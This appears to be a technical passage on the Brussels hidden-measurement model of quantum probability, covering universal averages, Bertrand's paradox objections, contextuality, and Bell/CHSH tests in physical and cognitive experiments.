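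In *Hidden measurements, hidden variables and the volume representation of transition probabilities*, the state of the measuring device is itself a random pure quantum state. Let λᵢ be the probability that this state would give answer i. The device produces the answer with the smallest λᵢ/pᵢ. This is the same rule as the membrane's, although the paper presents it in a different form and does not compare it with the race. The probabilities also agree, because the λᵢ of a random pure state are uniformly distributed over the simplex.

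This scheme uses one space of hidden states for all questions, whereas the extended Bloch representation gives each question its own membrane. A hidden state can still produce different answers depending on which alternatives the question offers, as the Kochen–Specker theorem requires for three or more outcomes. According to the paper, there is no accepted criterion for preferring one scheme over another. The 2026 theorem does not provide one, because it singles out the uniform density only once the membrane and its regions are fixed.

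## Why uniform breaking: averaging over many ways of choosing

Only the uniform membrane gives the Born rule for every state, but this does not explain why people should choose as if their bands were uniform. On the Brussels reading, all respondents start from the same point, and each has a band that breaks in its own way. In *The Unreasonable Success of Quantum Probability I*, Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi compare this to a physics laboratory that uses a different apparatus for each result. They ask why the pooled results should still follow the Born rule so well.

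For a given landing point, a respondent's chance of "yes" is the total density of their band below that point. Pooling respondents averages these chances, which gives the chance of "yes" on a single band with the average density. Suppose half the respondents have a band with density (1 + x)/2, which is weaker towards "yes", and the other half have its mirror image, (1 − x)/2. For a particle at 60 degrees, the first group says "yes" with probability 0.5625 and the second with probability 0.9375. The two densities average to 1/2 everywhere, so the pooled probability is 0.75, as the Born rule requires.

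So the respondents don't need uniform bands, as long as their uneven bands balance out. What needs explaining is why they should.

### Bands made of breakable and unbreakable cells

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *The unreasonable success of quantum probability II*, propose that pooling many people amounts to averaging over all possible ways in which a band can break. They call a measurement of this sort a universal measurement. The difficulty is to say what an average over all possible densities means, since there are infinitely many and no obvious way to give them equal weight. Their solution is to start with simplified bands:

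1. Divide the band into n cells of equal length.
2. Make each cell either breakable or unbreakable. A band breaks in each of its breakable cells with equal probability, and uniformly within a cell.
3. Leave out the band with no breakable cell, which could never produce an answer. This leaves 2ⁿ − 1 bands.
4. Average the probability of "yes" over these bands with equal weights.
5. Let n go to infinity.

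They compare this to the way mathematicians define a random continuous path, as the limit of a walk with smaller and smaller steps.

For n = 2 there are three bands. One can break in either half, one only in the lower half (next to the "no" end), and one only in the upper half. The probabilities of a break in the lower half are 1/2, 1 and 0 respectively, which average to 1/2. A particle that lands in the centre therefore ends at "yes" with an average probability of 1/2.

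For n = 3 there are seven bands, and the table shows how likely each one is to break in each cell.

| Breakable cells | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower and middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Lower and upper | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Middle and upper | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

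Each column adds up to 7/3, and dividing by seven gives 1/3. The average band is uniform for every n, because swapping two cells only reorders the list of bands. All cells must therefore have the same average, and since the n averages add up to 1, each is 1/n. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi proved this by a longer route, using induction and two identities that they obtained from a computer algebra program.

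They conclude that quantum probability is a "first order theory", a first approximation that works when nobody knows how the individual measurements differ. They don't claim that physical measurements are averages of this kind. The idea is more plausible in psychology, because participants in an experiment do differ.

They also give a robustness argument for uniform bands. Wherever a band is more likely to break than a uniform one, a small change in the particle's position has a larger effect on the probability of "yes". Every uneven band has such a place, so the uniform band has the smallest worst-case sensitivity. This might explain why physicists, who want reproducible results, end up with uniform measurements. That explanation is less convincing for polls, because pollsters don't choose respondents for the smoothness of their responses.

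### Bertrand's paradox and Shackel's objections

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel devotes a chapter of *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference* (2024) to the universal average. The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to events when we have no reason to distinguish between them. In 1889, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that seems to refute it. If an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we choose a chord of the circle at random, what is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle?

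Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's solution to Bertrand's paradox*, sets out the three classic answers:

- The angle between the chord and the tangent at its endpoint can be anything from 0 to 90 degrees, and the longer chords are those above 60 degrees. If all angles are equally likely, the probability is 1/3.
- Chords in a given direction all cross the same diameter at right angles, and the longer ones cross the inner half of each radius. If all crossing points are equally likely, the probability is 1/2.
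- The longer chords have their midpoints inside a circle of half the radius. If all midpoints in the disc are equally likely, the probability is 1/4.

Each of the three answers treats equal amounts of some quantity as equally likely, but the quantity differs. In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) interpret the problem as a proof that uniform probabilities can depend on how we label the outcomes.

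In *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox* (2014), Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi applied the universal average to the chords. They separated the "easy" problem of specifying the physical process that produces a chord from the "hard" problem of finding the probabilities once the process is known. Averaging over all ways of tossing a stick onto the circle gives 1/2, and over all ways of throwing two pebbles onto its edge gives 1/3.

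Sassoli de Bianchi summarises Shackel's criticism in four objections. One is about the 2014 proof that bands made of cells can imitate any other band. Imitating a band requires a single sequence of cellular bands that gives the right probabilities for every landing point. The order of the quantifiers in the proof was ambiguous and allowed a different sequence for each landing point, which is a weaker result.

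Another objection is that the cells and weights are arbitrary. If the band that breaks only in its upper half had weight 1/2 and the other two had 1/4 each, the lower half's average share would be 3/8 instead of 1/2. And if cells could differ in how easily they break, even two cells would give infinitely many bands, so "equal weights" would no longer have an obvious meaning.

Shackel also points out that the averages form a constant sequence. Every n already gives the uniform result, so taking the limit as n goes to infinity adds nothing, and the theorem looks trivial.

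The remaining objection is that Bertrand's paradox arises again in the choice of cells. Suppose the cells are equal in angle instead of length, so that each covers the landing points of an equal range of θ. The same averaging then gives "yes" a probability of 1 − θ/180°. At 60 degrees this is 0.67, whereas the Born rule gives 0.75. Averaging over "all possible ways of breaking" therefore leads to the Born rule only if one first chooses to measure the band by its length.

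### Indifference between equal parts

In October 2026, Sassoli de Bianchi replied by redefining a universal measurement as any indifferent random choice of bands. A random choice is indifferent if cutting a band into equal parts and gluing them together in a different order always gives a band as likely as the original, whether the parts are halves, quarters, eighths or smaller.

Every such choice has the same average. Swapping two equal parts does not change the likelihood of any band, so their average shares must be equal. With n equal parts, each average share is 1/n. This holds however fine the division, so the average cumulative curve is the straight line (1 + x)/2, which is the Born rule.

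This answers the objection about weights, because only bands that are rearrangements of each other need equal weights. With two cells, the fully breakable band can have any weight w, as long as the two half-breakable bands have (1 − w)/2 each. The lower half's average share is then w/2 + (1 − w)/2 = 1/2. The cells can also be breakable to any degree. The symmetry determines the average for every n, so the sequence of averages is constant. Sassoli de Bianchi also repairs the quantifiers by constructing a single sequence that works for all landing points except those where the original band has a spike, though the new theorem no longer depends on this step.

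He grants that the theorem may look almost tautological, since an average that treats all equal parts alike must itself be uniform. The theorem is still useful because it shows exactly what one has to assume. A calculation Aerts published in 1998 shows how easily that assumption fails. He took the bands of the ε-model and chose ε and d at random, with all permitted pairs equally likely. The stretches chosen this way cover the centre of the band much more often than its ends. The average density is 0.69 in the centre, compared with 0.5 for a uniform band, and falls to zero at the ends. For a particle at 60 degrees, the resulting formula gives "yes" a probability of 0.83.

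For a poll, assuming indifference means making a claim about the population. If people who readily say "yes" outnumber people who readily say "no", breaks will be more common near the "no" end, and the average band will not be uniform. Not knowing how respondents choose gives us no reason to expect their tendencies to cancel out. A larger sample won't make the average uniform either, since it only estimates the population's average more accurately.

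### Dirichlet processes and the coincidence probability

Sassoli de Bianchi also found that very few kinds of population can be indifferent at every scale. Unless at least one band has a spike, meaning a single point where it breaks with positive probability, every band in such a population must be uniform.

In the simplest varied population, each person's band breaks at one fixed point, and these points are spread evenly over the band across the population. Each person's answer is then predictable from the landing point, but the pooled answers follow the Born rule. A Dirichlet process, a tool from Bayesian statistics, gives more complicated bands. It places infinitely many possible breaking points at random on the band. The first point gets a random fraction of the total probability, the second gets a random fraction of what is left, and so on. A parameter α controls the size of these fractions,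 so a small α gives a few points nearly all the probability, and a large α spreads it over many points.

The Dirichlet process comes closest to the original idea of averaging over all possible bands. For any band, any finite set of landing points and any margin of error, the process has a positive probability of producing a band that matches the given one at those points within that margin.

A single number measures how much the bands in an indifferent population differ. Choose a band at random and let it break twice, as if it could be restored in between. The coincidence probability β is the chance that both breaks occur at exactly the same point. It is 0 if all bands are uniform, 1 if each band has one fixed breaking point, 1/k if each has k equally likely points, and 1/(1 + α) for the Dirichlet process. If p is the average probability of "yes" for a given landing point, individual probabilities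 vary around it with variance

β p(1 − p)

In physics, β would be detectable if an apparatus kept the same band for several runs. Two particles in the same state would then both give "yes" with probability p² + βp(1 − p). With p = 0.5 and β = 0.2, this is 0.30, compared with 0.25 for independent runs. Thomas Durt and colleagues looked for a related memory effect in an atomic interferometer and found none. Sassoli de Bianchi concludes that it may be that the apparatus gets a new band for every run, or that β is very small.

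The bands of 2014 have no spikes but can still differ from one another, because indifference applies only between their n cells, not between smaller parts. For a particle that lands in the centre, the probability of "yes" has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across bands with 100 cells, but this shrinks towards zero as n increases. In the limit, nearly every respondent follows the Born rule individually, so the construction removes the differences between people that the average was supposed to explain.

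### What the length of the band means

Sassoli de Bianchi accepts the point about parameterisation and proves that no universal average can avoid it. Suppose a choice of bands were indifferent even when parts could be stretched or compressed to fit into new places. Any segment of the band would have the same average share of the breaks as any smaller segment inside it, so every share would have to be zero. Indifference therefore requires some way of measuring size.

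For a spin, the length of the band comes from the geometry of the quantum state space, and up to a constant factor it is the only measure that the symmetries of quantum mechanics allow. The universal average also assumes that the particle falls perpendicularly onto the band. With a different landing rule, the same average would give different probabilities. Other landing rules are mathematically consistent for a yes-no question, but for three or more outcomes Gleason's theorem leaves much less freedom.

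An opinion has no length that anyone can measure independently. For a single question, stretching part of the band and moving the landing points with it leaves every probability unchanged. Such stretching can turn any average cumulative curve that rises steadily into a straight line. The claim that respondents average to a uniform band therefore cannot be tested until other information fixes where the particle lands.

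The two-stage gamble provides such information if winning and losing the first toss put the particle at opposite ends of one band. With a uniform average band, the two acceptance rates would add up to 1, but they added up to more than 1. So on a single sphere, the participants' bands did not average to a uniform one.

### When the same person answers twice

Even if single answers average to the Born rule, sequences of answers may not. Suppose half the respondents have bands that can break only below the centre, and the other half have bands that can break only above it. The particle starts 90 degrees from the "yes" end of A, and the bands for A and B are at 90 degrees to each other, so it lands in the centre of the band both times. In the first group, every break is below the particle, so these respondents say "yes" to both questions, while those in the second group say "no" to both.

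Each question gets 50% "yes", as the Born rule predicts. But half of the respondents say "yes" twice, whereas uniform bands at these angles would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Multiplying the two average probabilities gives the wrong result here because the respondents who say "yes" to A are not a random sample of the population. Their bands make "yes" more likely on both questions.

Aerts and colleagues analysed this problem in 2018 by introducing a "collective participant", an imaginary person whose answers have the same frequencies as the whole group's. This person has many sub-minds and, for single questions, uses a different one each time, so no memory carries over from one answer to the next. When people answer two questions in a row, the same sub-mind has to answer both. Aerts and colleagues conclude that the standard quantum formalism may then fail for the group, even if it works for each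 question asked alone.

Their example uses the same two types of band, but the particle starts at A's "yes" end. If the two "yes" ends are 60 degrees apart, 75% say "yes" to B when it comes first, in agreement with the Born rule. When A comes first, everyone says "yes" to it and 25% then say "no" to B. When B comes first, only 12.5% give different answers to the two questions. In general, the share giving different answers changes by ½(1 − cos θ)² between the two orders, where θ is the angle between the two "yes" ends. The QQ equality requires this change to be zero, so no Hilbert-space model of any size can reproduce these answers.

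This population is not indifferent in the sense of 2026, but an indifferent one can fail in the same way. Suppose each person uses one fixed breaking point for both questions, and these points are spread evenly over the population. With the same starting point and angle, 25% give unlike answers when A comes first, and nobody does when B comes first. For other indifferent populations, Sassoli de Bianchi's formulas imply a difference of β/4 if each person uses the same band for both questions.

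The averages carry over to sequences if a person's band for A is unrelated to their band for B. The pooled answers are then the same as those from one sphere with uniform bands. But such answers must satisfy the reciprocity equations, which most of the survey data violate.

Real polls tend to satisfy the QQ equality but violate reciprocity. A different kind of population would produce this pattern. Suppose half the respondents have bands that break only in the middle half, the rest have bands that break only in the two outer quarters, and each person uses the same band for both questions. The average band is then uniform, and each person's band is symmetric about its centre.

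Suppose the particle lands at 0.5 on A's band, and the two "yes" ends are 60 degrees apart. Then 75% of people say "yes" to A. Of these, 17% then say "no" to B, while 50% of those who said "no" to A then say "yes" to B. This violates reciprocity, which requires the two shares to be equal. Unlike answers still make up 25% of the total in both question orders, as the QQ equality requires. As before, this equality comes from the symmetry of each person's band and doesn't depend on a uniform average. The survey results are therefore better evidence that individuals treat "yes" and "no" alike than that a population favours no part of the band.

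### Testing the claim on individuals

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi said in 2014 that they planned to develop the idea of universal measurements experimentally. A direct test would need each person's probability of "yes", which is hard to measure because people remember their answers. But Aerts and colleagues point out that people can estimate the probabilities of their own answers.

These estimates would allow a test of indifference that does not depend on the length scale used to measure the band. In an indifferent population, the variance of individual probabilities divided by p(1 − p) must be the same number, β, for every landing point. If individual probabilities had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points on a question with 50% "yes", β would be 0.16, and the standard deviation should be 16 points on a question with 80% "yes". A clear mismatch would count against indifference. The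 test assumes that everyone starts from the same point and that their bands break in the same way for both questions. It also needs fairly accurate estimates, because errors in people's judgments of themselves would add to the variance.

Perceptual judgments might give better data. An observer can compare the brightness of two fields hundreds of times without recognising earlier pairs, so an experimenter could measure how that observer's probability of answering "left" rises with the difference in brightness. If different observers had smooth curves of different shapes, the population could not be indifferent at every scale, because that would require all bands without spikes to be the same. Their average band could still be uniform, but that would be a fact about these particular observers, which indifference could not explain.

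## Joint questions and the limits of a classical picture

The sphere model obtains quantum statistics from a classical mechanism without contradicting some well-known theorems about hidden variables. Theorems by Andrew Gleason and by Kochen and Specker concern single questions with three or more answers, and they do not rule out hidden measurements. Bell's theorem concerns pairs of questions asked in two places. Hidden measurements can match the quantum predictions for such pairs only if asking a question in one place affects what happens in the other.

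### Questions that share an answer

In quantum theory, different questions can have an answer in common. Three perpendicular axes, one vertical and two horizontal, can represent the answers to a three-answer question. Turning the horizontal axes around the vertical one gives a new question that keeps the answer on the vertical axis and replaces the other two. By the Born rule, the probability of the shared answer depends only on the angle between the state arrow and the vertical axis, so it is the same for both questions.

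Gleason's theorem assumes that each axis has the same probability regardless of which alternatives come with it, and that the probabilities of the answers to any question add up to 1. Gleason proved that in three or more dimensions, such probabilities must follow the Born rule for some quantum state, pure or mixed. Born probabilities change gradually as an axis turns, so they cannot all be 0 or 1. This rules out hidden states that fix every answer in advance, regardless of the alternatives.

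Kochen and Specker proved the same impossibility with a finite set of questions. A later, shorter argument uses 18 axes in four dimensions. These axes can form nine questions with four answers each, with every axis belonging to exactly two questions. If a hidden state gave one "yes" per question, there would be nine "yes" answers. But each axis with a "yes" counts twice, so the total would have to be even.

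Both arguments assume that a hidden state gives an axis the same "yes" or "no" in every question that contains it. On a membrane, the answer depends on the state, the whole question and the breaking point together. The result is the answer i with the smallest λᵢ/pᵢ, where λ gives the breaking point and p the Born probabilities. Suppose two questions share answer 1, and both membranes break at λ = (0.4, 0.25, 0.35):

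| Born probabilities | λ₁/p₁ | λ₂/p₂ | λ₃/p₃ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.75 | Answer 1 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 3.50 | Answer 2 |

Answer 1 has the same probability in both rows, but the second question leads to answer 2 because its alternatives divide the remaining probability differently. Over many runs, answer 1 still occurs half the time for each question.

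Using the same λ for both membranes is a convention, because the two membranes never break in the same run and the model doesn't specify which point of one corresponds to which point of the other. The regions for answer 1 have equal areas, so one could match the points differently and have both membranes give answer 1 for the same values of λ. But no matching can achieve this for all questions at once, by Kochen and Specker's theorem.

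This escape depends less on the location of the hidden variable than Sassoli de Bianchi's explanation suggests. He attributes it to the breaking point's place in the interaction, but a hidden variable inside the particle would allow the same escape if the answer could depend on the whole question. The membrane does give a reason for this dependence, since each question has its own membrane.

According to Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, audiences sometimes objected that the sphere machine works only because a two-answer system is too simple for Gleason's theorem to apply. Kochen and Specker had said that nobody could build a real model like theirs for more than two dimensions. The Brussels group first replied with a mechanical model of a three-dimensional system, which Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi admit was inelegant and somewhat ad hoc. The membrane is a more general but less mechanical reply.

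### Two separate spheres

Bell's theorem of 1964 is harder to avoid. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt gave it its usual form in 1969, and CHSH stands for their initials. Two particles leave a common source and arrive at two stations. The left station asks question A or A′, and the right station asks B or B′. Let E(A,B) be the probability that the two answers are alike minus the probability that they differ. The CHSH quantity is

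S = E(A,B) + E(A,B′) + E(A′,B) − E(A′,B′)

The minus sign can stand before any one of the four terms, and only the size of S matters.

Suppose each particle is on its own sphere, and the two bands break independently. Count "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. For a given pair of starting positions, let a, a′, b and b′ be the average answers to the four questions, each between −1 and 1. On a uniform band, the average answer is simply the landing point. Since the bands break independently, E(A,B) is the product ab, and therefore

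S = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′) ≤ |b + b′| + |b − b′| ≤ 2

The same steps show that S cannot be below −2. If the source sends out pairs with random but related starting positions, S is an average of values between −2 and 2, so it stays within these limits. The limits also hold for uneven bands. They hold even if a common cause fixes both breaking points in advance, as long as nothing on one side depends on the question asked on the other.

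For example, suppose the two particles always start at opposite points of their spheres, in a random direction. With uniform bands, E is −(cos α)/3, where α is the angle between the two "yes" ends. For three pairs of questions at 45 degrees and one at 135 degrees, the size of S is then 0.94. If the bands can break only in the centre, E is −(1 − α/90°), and the size of S reaches 2 but does not exceed it.

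Quantum theory predicts that E is −cos α for a pair of spins in the singlet state, in which measurements along the same axis always give opposite results. The same angles then give S a magnitude of 2√2, or about 2.83, and many experiments have confirmed that it exceeds 2. Attaching the hidden variables to the measuring devices therefore does not avoid the limit set by Bell's theorem if each device acts only on its own particle.

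### A rod and a tube

Aerts found two ways to exceed 2 with ordinary objects, and both connect the two sides. *The Violation of Bell Inequalities in the Macroworld*, by Aerts, Aerts and colleagues, describes a model from 1991 in which a rigid but extendable rod joins the particles. Both particles start at the centres of their spheres, and the measurement has three steps:

1. The left particle lies in the middle of its band, which pulls it to either end with probability 1/2.
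2. The rod moves the right particle to the opposite point of its own sphere.
3. The right particle falls onto its own band, which breaks uniformly and gives the second answer.

If the left answer is "yes", the right particle lands at −cos α and gives "yes" with probability (1 − cos α)/2. If the left answer is "no", it lands at cos α. So E = −cos α and the maximum of S is 2.83, the same as for the singlet state.

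Through the rod, the left question determines the line along which the right particle moves. The direction along that line depends on where the left band breaks, which the experimenter on the left cannot control. The right particle goes either way equally often, so 50% of the answers on the right are "yes" whatever the left question is, and an experimenter on the right cannot work out the left question from those answers alone.

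Aerts and colleagues also vary ρ, the greatest distance that the rod can move the right particle from the centre, and ε, the greatest distance from its own centre at which each band can break. At the angles used above, the size of S is 2√2 ρ/ε, up to a maximum of 4. With ρ = 1, narrowing the breakable stretch from ε = 1 to ε = 0.71 raises S from 2.83 to 4. With a uniform band (ε = 1) and ρ = 0.5, S is 1.41. Aerts and colleagues conclude that the connection causes the violation and that randomness in the band reduces it.

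For spins, the rod cannot be an ordinary object. Physicists have placed the stations so far apart that no signal travelling at the speed of light could pass between them in time. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi infer that the connection is "non-spatial". Their extended Bloch representation treats the pair as a single object with four joint answers and a state described by 15 coordinates. Six give the particles' positions in their own spheres, and the other nine describe how the particles' answers are related. In the singlet state the first six are all zero, so the two spheres, viewed separately, do not show the connection.

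Aerts's older example uses two vessels of transparent water, joined by a tube and holding 20 litres in total. An experimenter at each vessel either siphons off water and checks whether more than 10 litres has collected, or takes a spoonful and checks whether the water is transparent. To avoid a tie, exactly 10 litres counts as "yes" at the right vessel only. If both experimenters siphon, exactly one of them gets "yes", so E = −1. Every other combination gives two "yes" answers, so E = +1. The size of S is therefore 4, the largest value possible.

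Here, a siphon on one side takes water that would otherwise flow to the other. If the right side uses only a spoon, the left siphon is certain to collect more than 10 litres, but this is no longer certain if the right side also uses a siphon. *A Potentiality and Conceptuality Interpretation of Quantum Physics* (2010) acknowledges that this example violates Bell's locality condition. *Compatibility and Separability for Classical and Quantum Entanglement* attributes the high value of S to the vessels behaving "too deterministically", and notes that adding chance to the tests can lower S to within the quantum range.

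### Pairs of questions put to people

In a cognitive Bell test, one person answers both questions. The earliest examples from Brussels were thought experiments. In *The Violation of Bell Inequalities in the Macroworld*, one of the researchers, Liane Gabora, reads a note that asks her to think of one of the centre's two cats, Glimmer and Inkling. If one cat walks in, she thinks of that cat and hears its bell. If both walk in, she can still think of only one, but if she only listens, she hears two bells.

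Aerts, Broekaert and Gabora set this out as a table of four joint experiments, with E = −1 when Gabora must think of one of two cats and E = +1 in the other three. S is again 4, but only because the example stipulates that both cats are wearing bells and that seeing a cat always makes her think of it. Her single thought has the same role as the 20 litres of water, because it can be about only one cat.

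Aerts, Czachor and D'Hooghe construct a similar case from the sentence "The pet eats the food". One girl believes the dog is eating, and her sister believes she smells the cat's food. Each statement is credible by itself, but the two conflict if neither pet ever touches the other's food. This case also gives a value of 4. They expect a lower value from real participants, because some would conclude that the dog had eaten the cat's food.

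Later tests collected data. Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo asked 81 people to choose an animal and a sound that made a good example of "The Animal Acts". Dzhafarov and Kujala (2012), in *On selective influences, marginal selectivity, and Bell/CHSH inequalities*, reprint the full results, from which the following values of E can be calculated:

| Animals offered | Sounds offered | Most popular pair | E |
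|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or Bear | Growls or Whinnies | Horse, Whinnies (63%) | −0.778 |
| Horse or Bear | Snorts or Meows | Horse, Snorts (59%) | 0.358 |
| Tiger or Cat | Growls or Whinnies | Tiger, Growls (78%) | 0.655 |
| Tiger or Cat | Snorts or Meows | Cat, Meows (67%) | 0.630 |

With the minus sign before the first term, S is 2.42. The meanings of the words explain the pattern, since people know which animals make which sounds.

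Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2017), in *Spin and Wind Directions II*, discuss a test in which 85 people chose examples of "Two Different Wind Directions". Each example combined a direction from one pair, either North and South or East and West, with a direction from a diagonal pair, such as Northeast and Southwest. People preferred directions that were far apart. When they could combine North or South with Northeast or Southwest, 55% chose North and Southwest, and only 13% chose North and Northeast. S was 2.47. *Spin and Wind Directions I* (2015) describes the closeness of this result to the values found with pairs of spins as "particularly striking", because both experiments concern directions in space.

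### When one question shifts the answers to the other

Dzhafarov and Kujala object that such values of S are uninformative unless the data satisfy a condition called marginal selectivity. Under this condition, the share of people who choose each animal does not depend on which sounds the experimenter offers, and the share who choose each sound does not depend on which animals are offered. In the *Animal Acts* data, 13.5% chose Cat over Tiger when the sounds were Growls and Whinnies, but 76.6% did when the sounds were Snorts and Meows. The obvious explanation is that the sounds influenced the choice of animal.

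The limit of 2 applies only if each answer depends on nothing but its own question and a common source of chance. The shift in the share for Cat already shows that this assumption is false, so a value of 2.42 is no further evidence against it. A low value would not show that the assumption holds either. Dzhafarov and Kujala give an invented example in which S is 0 but marginal selectivity fails. Arthur Fine's 1982 theorem implies that fixed answers to the four questions are possible exactly when marginal selectivity holds and S is between −2 and 2 for every position of the minus sign. *A probabilistic framework for analysing the compositionality of conceptual combinations* (2013) therefore recommends checking marginal selectivity first.

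Dzhafarov's group then developed a test that allows for such shifts, called Contextuality-by-Default. It treats "Tiger or Cat?" with one pair of sounds and "Tiger or Cat?" with the other pair as two separate variables. Since the share for Cat moves from 13.5% to 76.6%, at least 63.1% of people would have to choose differently in the two situations. The test asks whether one can fit all the joint results together with no more changes than these minimum amounts. Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, give the criterion for four questions:

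ΔC = S − 2 − (sum of the four shifts in average answers)

Here S is the largest absolute value obtained by changing the position of the minus sign. They call the data contextual if ΔC is positive. Because "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, each average shifts by twice as much as the share of "yes" answers. For *The Animal Acts*, the shares shift by about 6, 56, 63 and 64 percentage points, so the shifts in the averages add up to 3.78, and ΔC is −3.36.

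For the wind directions, the published frequencies give a ΔC of about −0.2, which is closer to zero, so sampling error matters more. The formula uses the absolute values of the shifts, so random differences add to the total and push ΔC down. Aerts and colleagues found that only one of the four shifts was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

Dzhafarov and colleagues found no convincing contextuality in any other behavioural data they examined. One study asked people to interpret ambiguous word pairs such as "apple chip" after seeing other words, such as "banana" or "circuit". All 23 word pairs gave negative values, from −2.88 to −0.42. In the group's own experiments, participants adjusted one shape until it looked the same as another. The value was never positive, however the group divided the settings into high and low.

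The test also applies to two questions asked in both orders. ΔC is then the difference between the two values of E, minus the shifts in the two averages. The QQ equality, which the quantum model predicts, makes the two values of E equal, so ΔC cannot be positive. Any poll that satisfies the equality therefore shows no contextuality on this test. The baseball poll violates the equality, but its order effects are so large that ΔC is still −0.42.

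*On Contextuality in Behavioral Data* (2015) said only that the group had not found contextuality "yet". The group later designed an experiment to make S as large as possible, and reported a positive result in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* (2017). Participants read about four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story. Two of them are beautiful, the evil Snow Queen and the kind Gerda, and two are unattractive, the evil Troll and the kind old Finn woman. Each participant then chose one of two characters and one of two matching characteristics.

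*True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018) points out that S must be 4 if everyone answers correctly. ΔC is then positive if the four shifts in shares add up to less than 100 percentage points. The experimenters could not control these shifts. The positive result shows that people can produce this statistical pattern, but the mechanism is ordinary, since the instructions required the two choices to match and participants saw both on the same screen.

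The corrected test distinguishes between Aerts's two machines, the vessels and the rod model. When both sides of the vessels use siphons, the two shares of "yes" are a total of 100 percentage points lower than when one side uses a siphon and the other a spoon. The averages therefore shift by a total of 2, and ΔC is 0. The two-cats example has the same structure and the same value. In the rod model the averages don't shift, so ΔC is 0.83. These values have not been published, but they follow from the formula. A positive ΔC rules out only a direct influence that changes no more answers than the shifts in shares require. It does not rule out direct influence altogether, since the rod is as much a physical influence as the tube.

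### The reply from Brussels

*Quantum entanglement in physical and cognitive systems* (2019) replies that failures of marginal selectivity should be expected. If two parts are connected strongly enough to exceed the CHSH limit, there is no general reason why each part's shares should stay the same. The paper also notes that physicists have seen such failures in the laboratory. Alain Aspect, who led some of the best-known Bell experiments, mentioned them in his doctoral thesis, though physicists usually attribute them to imperfect equipment.

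The usual quantum description of a Bell test uses product measurements, which keep the left and right questions separate and guarantee marginal selectivity. *Quantum Entanglement in Concept Combinations* (2013) instead represents *The Animal Acts* with "entangled measurements", which have axes only for the pair of questions as a whole. *Entanglement in Cognition violating Bell Inequalities Beyond Cirel'son's Bound* (2021) adds that the connection can be located entirely in the state only if marginal selectivity holds, and that otherwise it belongs to the joint measurements.

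If measurements can be entangled, then for any state in four dimensions and any four probabilities that add up to 1, there are four perpendicular axes that produce those probabilities. When each of the four pairs of questions can have its own axes, the model fits every possible result, including values of S between 2.83 and 4. A good fit is therefore not evidence for the model, though it would be if the axes for one pair of questions followed from those for the others.

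Aerts and colleagues also proposed a version of the wind experiment that satisfies marginal selectivity. Before each run, the experimenter tosses a coin. On heads, North counts as the first answer and South as the second, and on tails the order is reversed. The same toss also determines the order of the other directions. Every answer then has a share of 50%, while S remains 2.47, so ΔC becomes 0.47. Aerts and colleagues calculated these results from the answers of the original 85 people, assuming these people would choose consistently, and did not run the new version.

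Critics had pointed out that one can always transform data in this way and leave S unchanged. Aerts and colleagues reply that they are describing an experimental procedure, not a statistical adjustment. But the same coin would give the water vessels a ΔC of 2, even though the tube would still connect them. The coin reverses both answers together, so it hides the shifts in the shares but doesn't change the agreement between answers. Anyone who recorded the coin tosses could recover the shifts.

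The significance test also wrongly counts each person's answers twice. The reported p-value of 0.01 is for 170 "estimations", which came from only 85 people. Counting each person once would raise the p-value to roughly 0.05 to 0.07. A second version of the test uses eight rotations and counts the same people eight times.

The averages over these eight rotations fit the singlet state with product measurements. However, the fitted axes are 52 degrees apart, while the wind directions are 45 degrees apart, and the axes do not lie in one plane as compass directions do.

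A stronger part of the reply uses a rod model with uneven bands to show that large values of S and failures of marginal selectivity can have different causes. In an invented example, the left band is uniform, but the right band has density (1 + x)/2, so it is more likely to break near its "yes" end. The right station then gets "yes" with probability (1 + cos² α)/4, which is 25% if the two bands are at right angles and 50% if they lie along the same line. The rod still creates the connection, but the uneven band makes the right station's share of "yes" answers depend on the angle between the bands.

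### Putting the questions into the sample space

Aerts, Czachor and D'Hooghe write that a single violation of Bell's inequalities rules out a Kolmogorov model. This is true only if the model treats "chooses Cat" as the same event whichever sounds are offered. The earlier three-question poll depended on a similar assumption, that having a settled "yes" is the same as saying "yes".

Without this identification, a Kolmogorov model always exists. Each point of the sample space can represent a type of person with a separate pair of answers for each of the four pairs of questions. One type might choose Tiger and Growls from one set of options, and Cat and Meows from another. Dzhafarov and Kujala note that 2⁸, or 256, types are always enough, since four pairs of questions require eight answers. If each answer depended only on its own question, four answers would describe each type, and 16 types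 would be enough.

The sample space can also include the questions. If an experimenter presents the four combinations of animals and sounds equally often, the probability of being offered Tiger or Cat with Growls or Whinnies and choosing Tiger and Growls is 0.778/4, or about 19%. The reported 77.8% is then the conditional probability of that choice given those options. Each combination has its own quarter of the sample space, and Kolmogorov's axioms do not require the conditional probabilities in different quarters to agree.

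In *The Violation of Bell Inequalities in the Macroworld*, Aerts and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind and apply it to both the vessels and the singlet state. Once they distinguish every event by the joint experiment in which it occurs, neither example violates the inequalities. They conclude that the violation by the vessels is as genuine as the violation by spins. The same mathematics applies to both, but for distant spins, relativity gives physicists an independent reason to expect that a question on one side cannot affect the other. That reason doesn't apply to the vessels, which are visibly connected by a tube.

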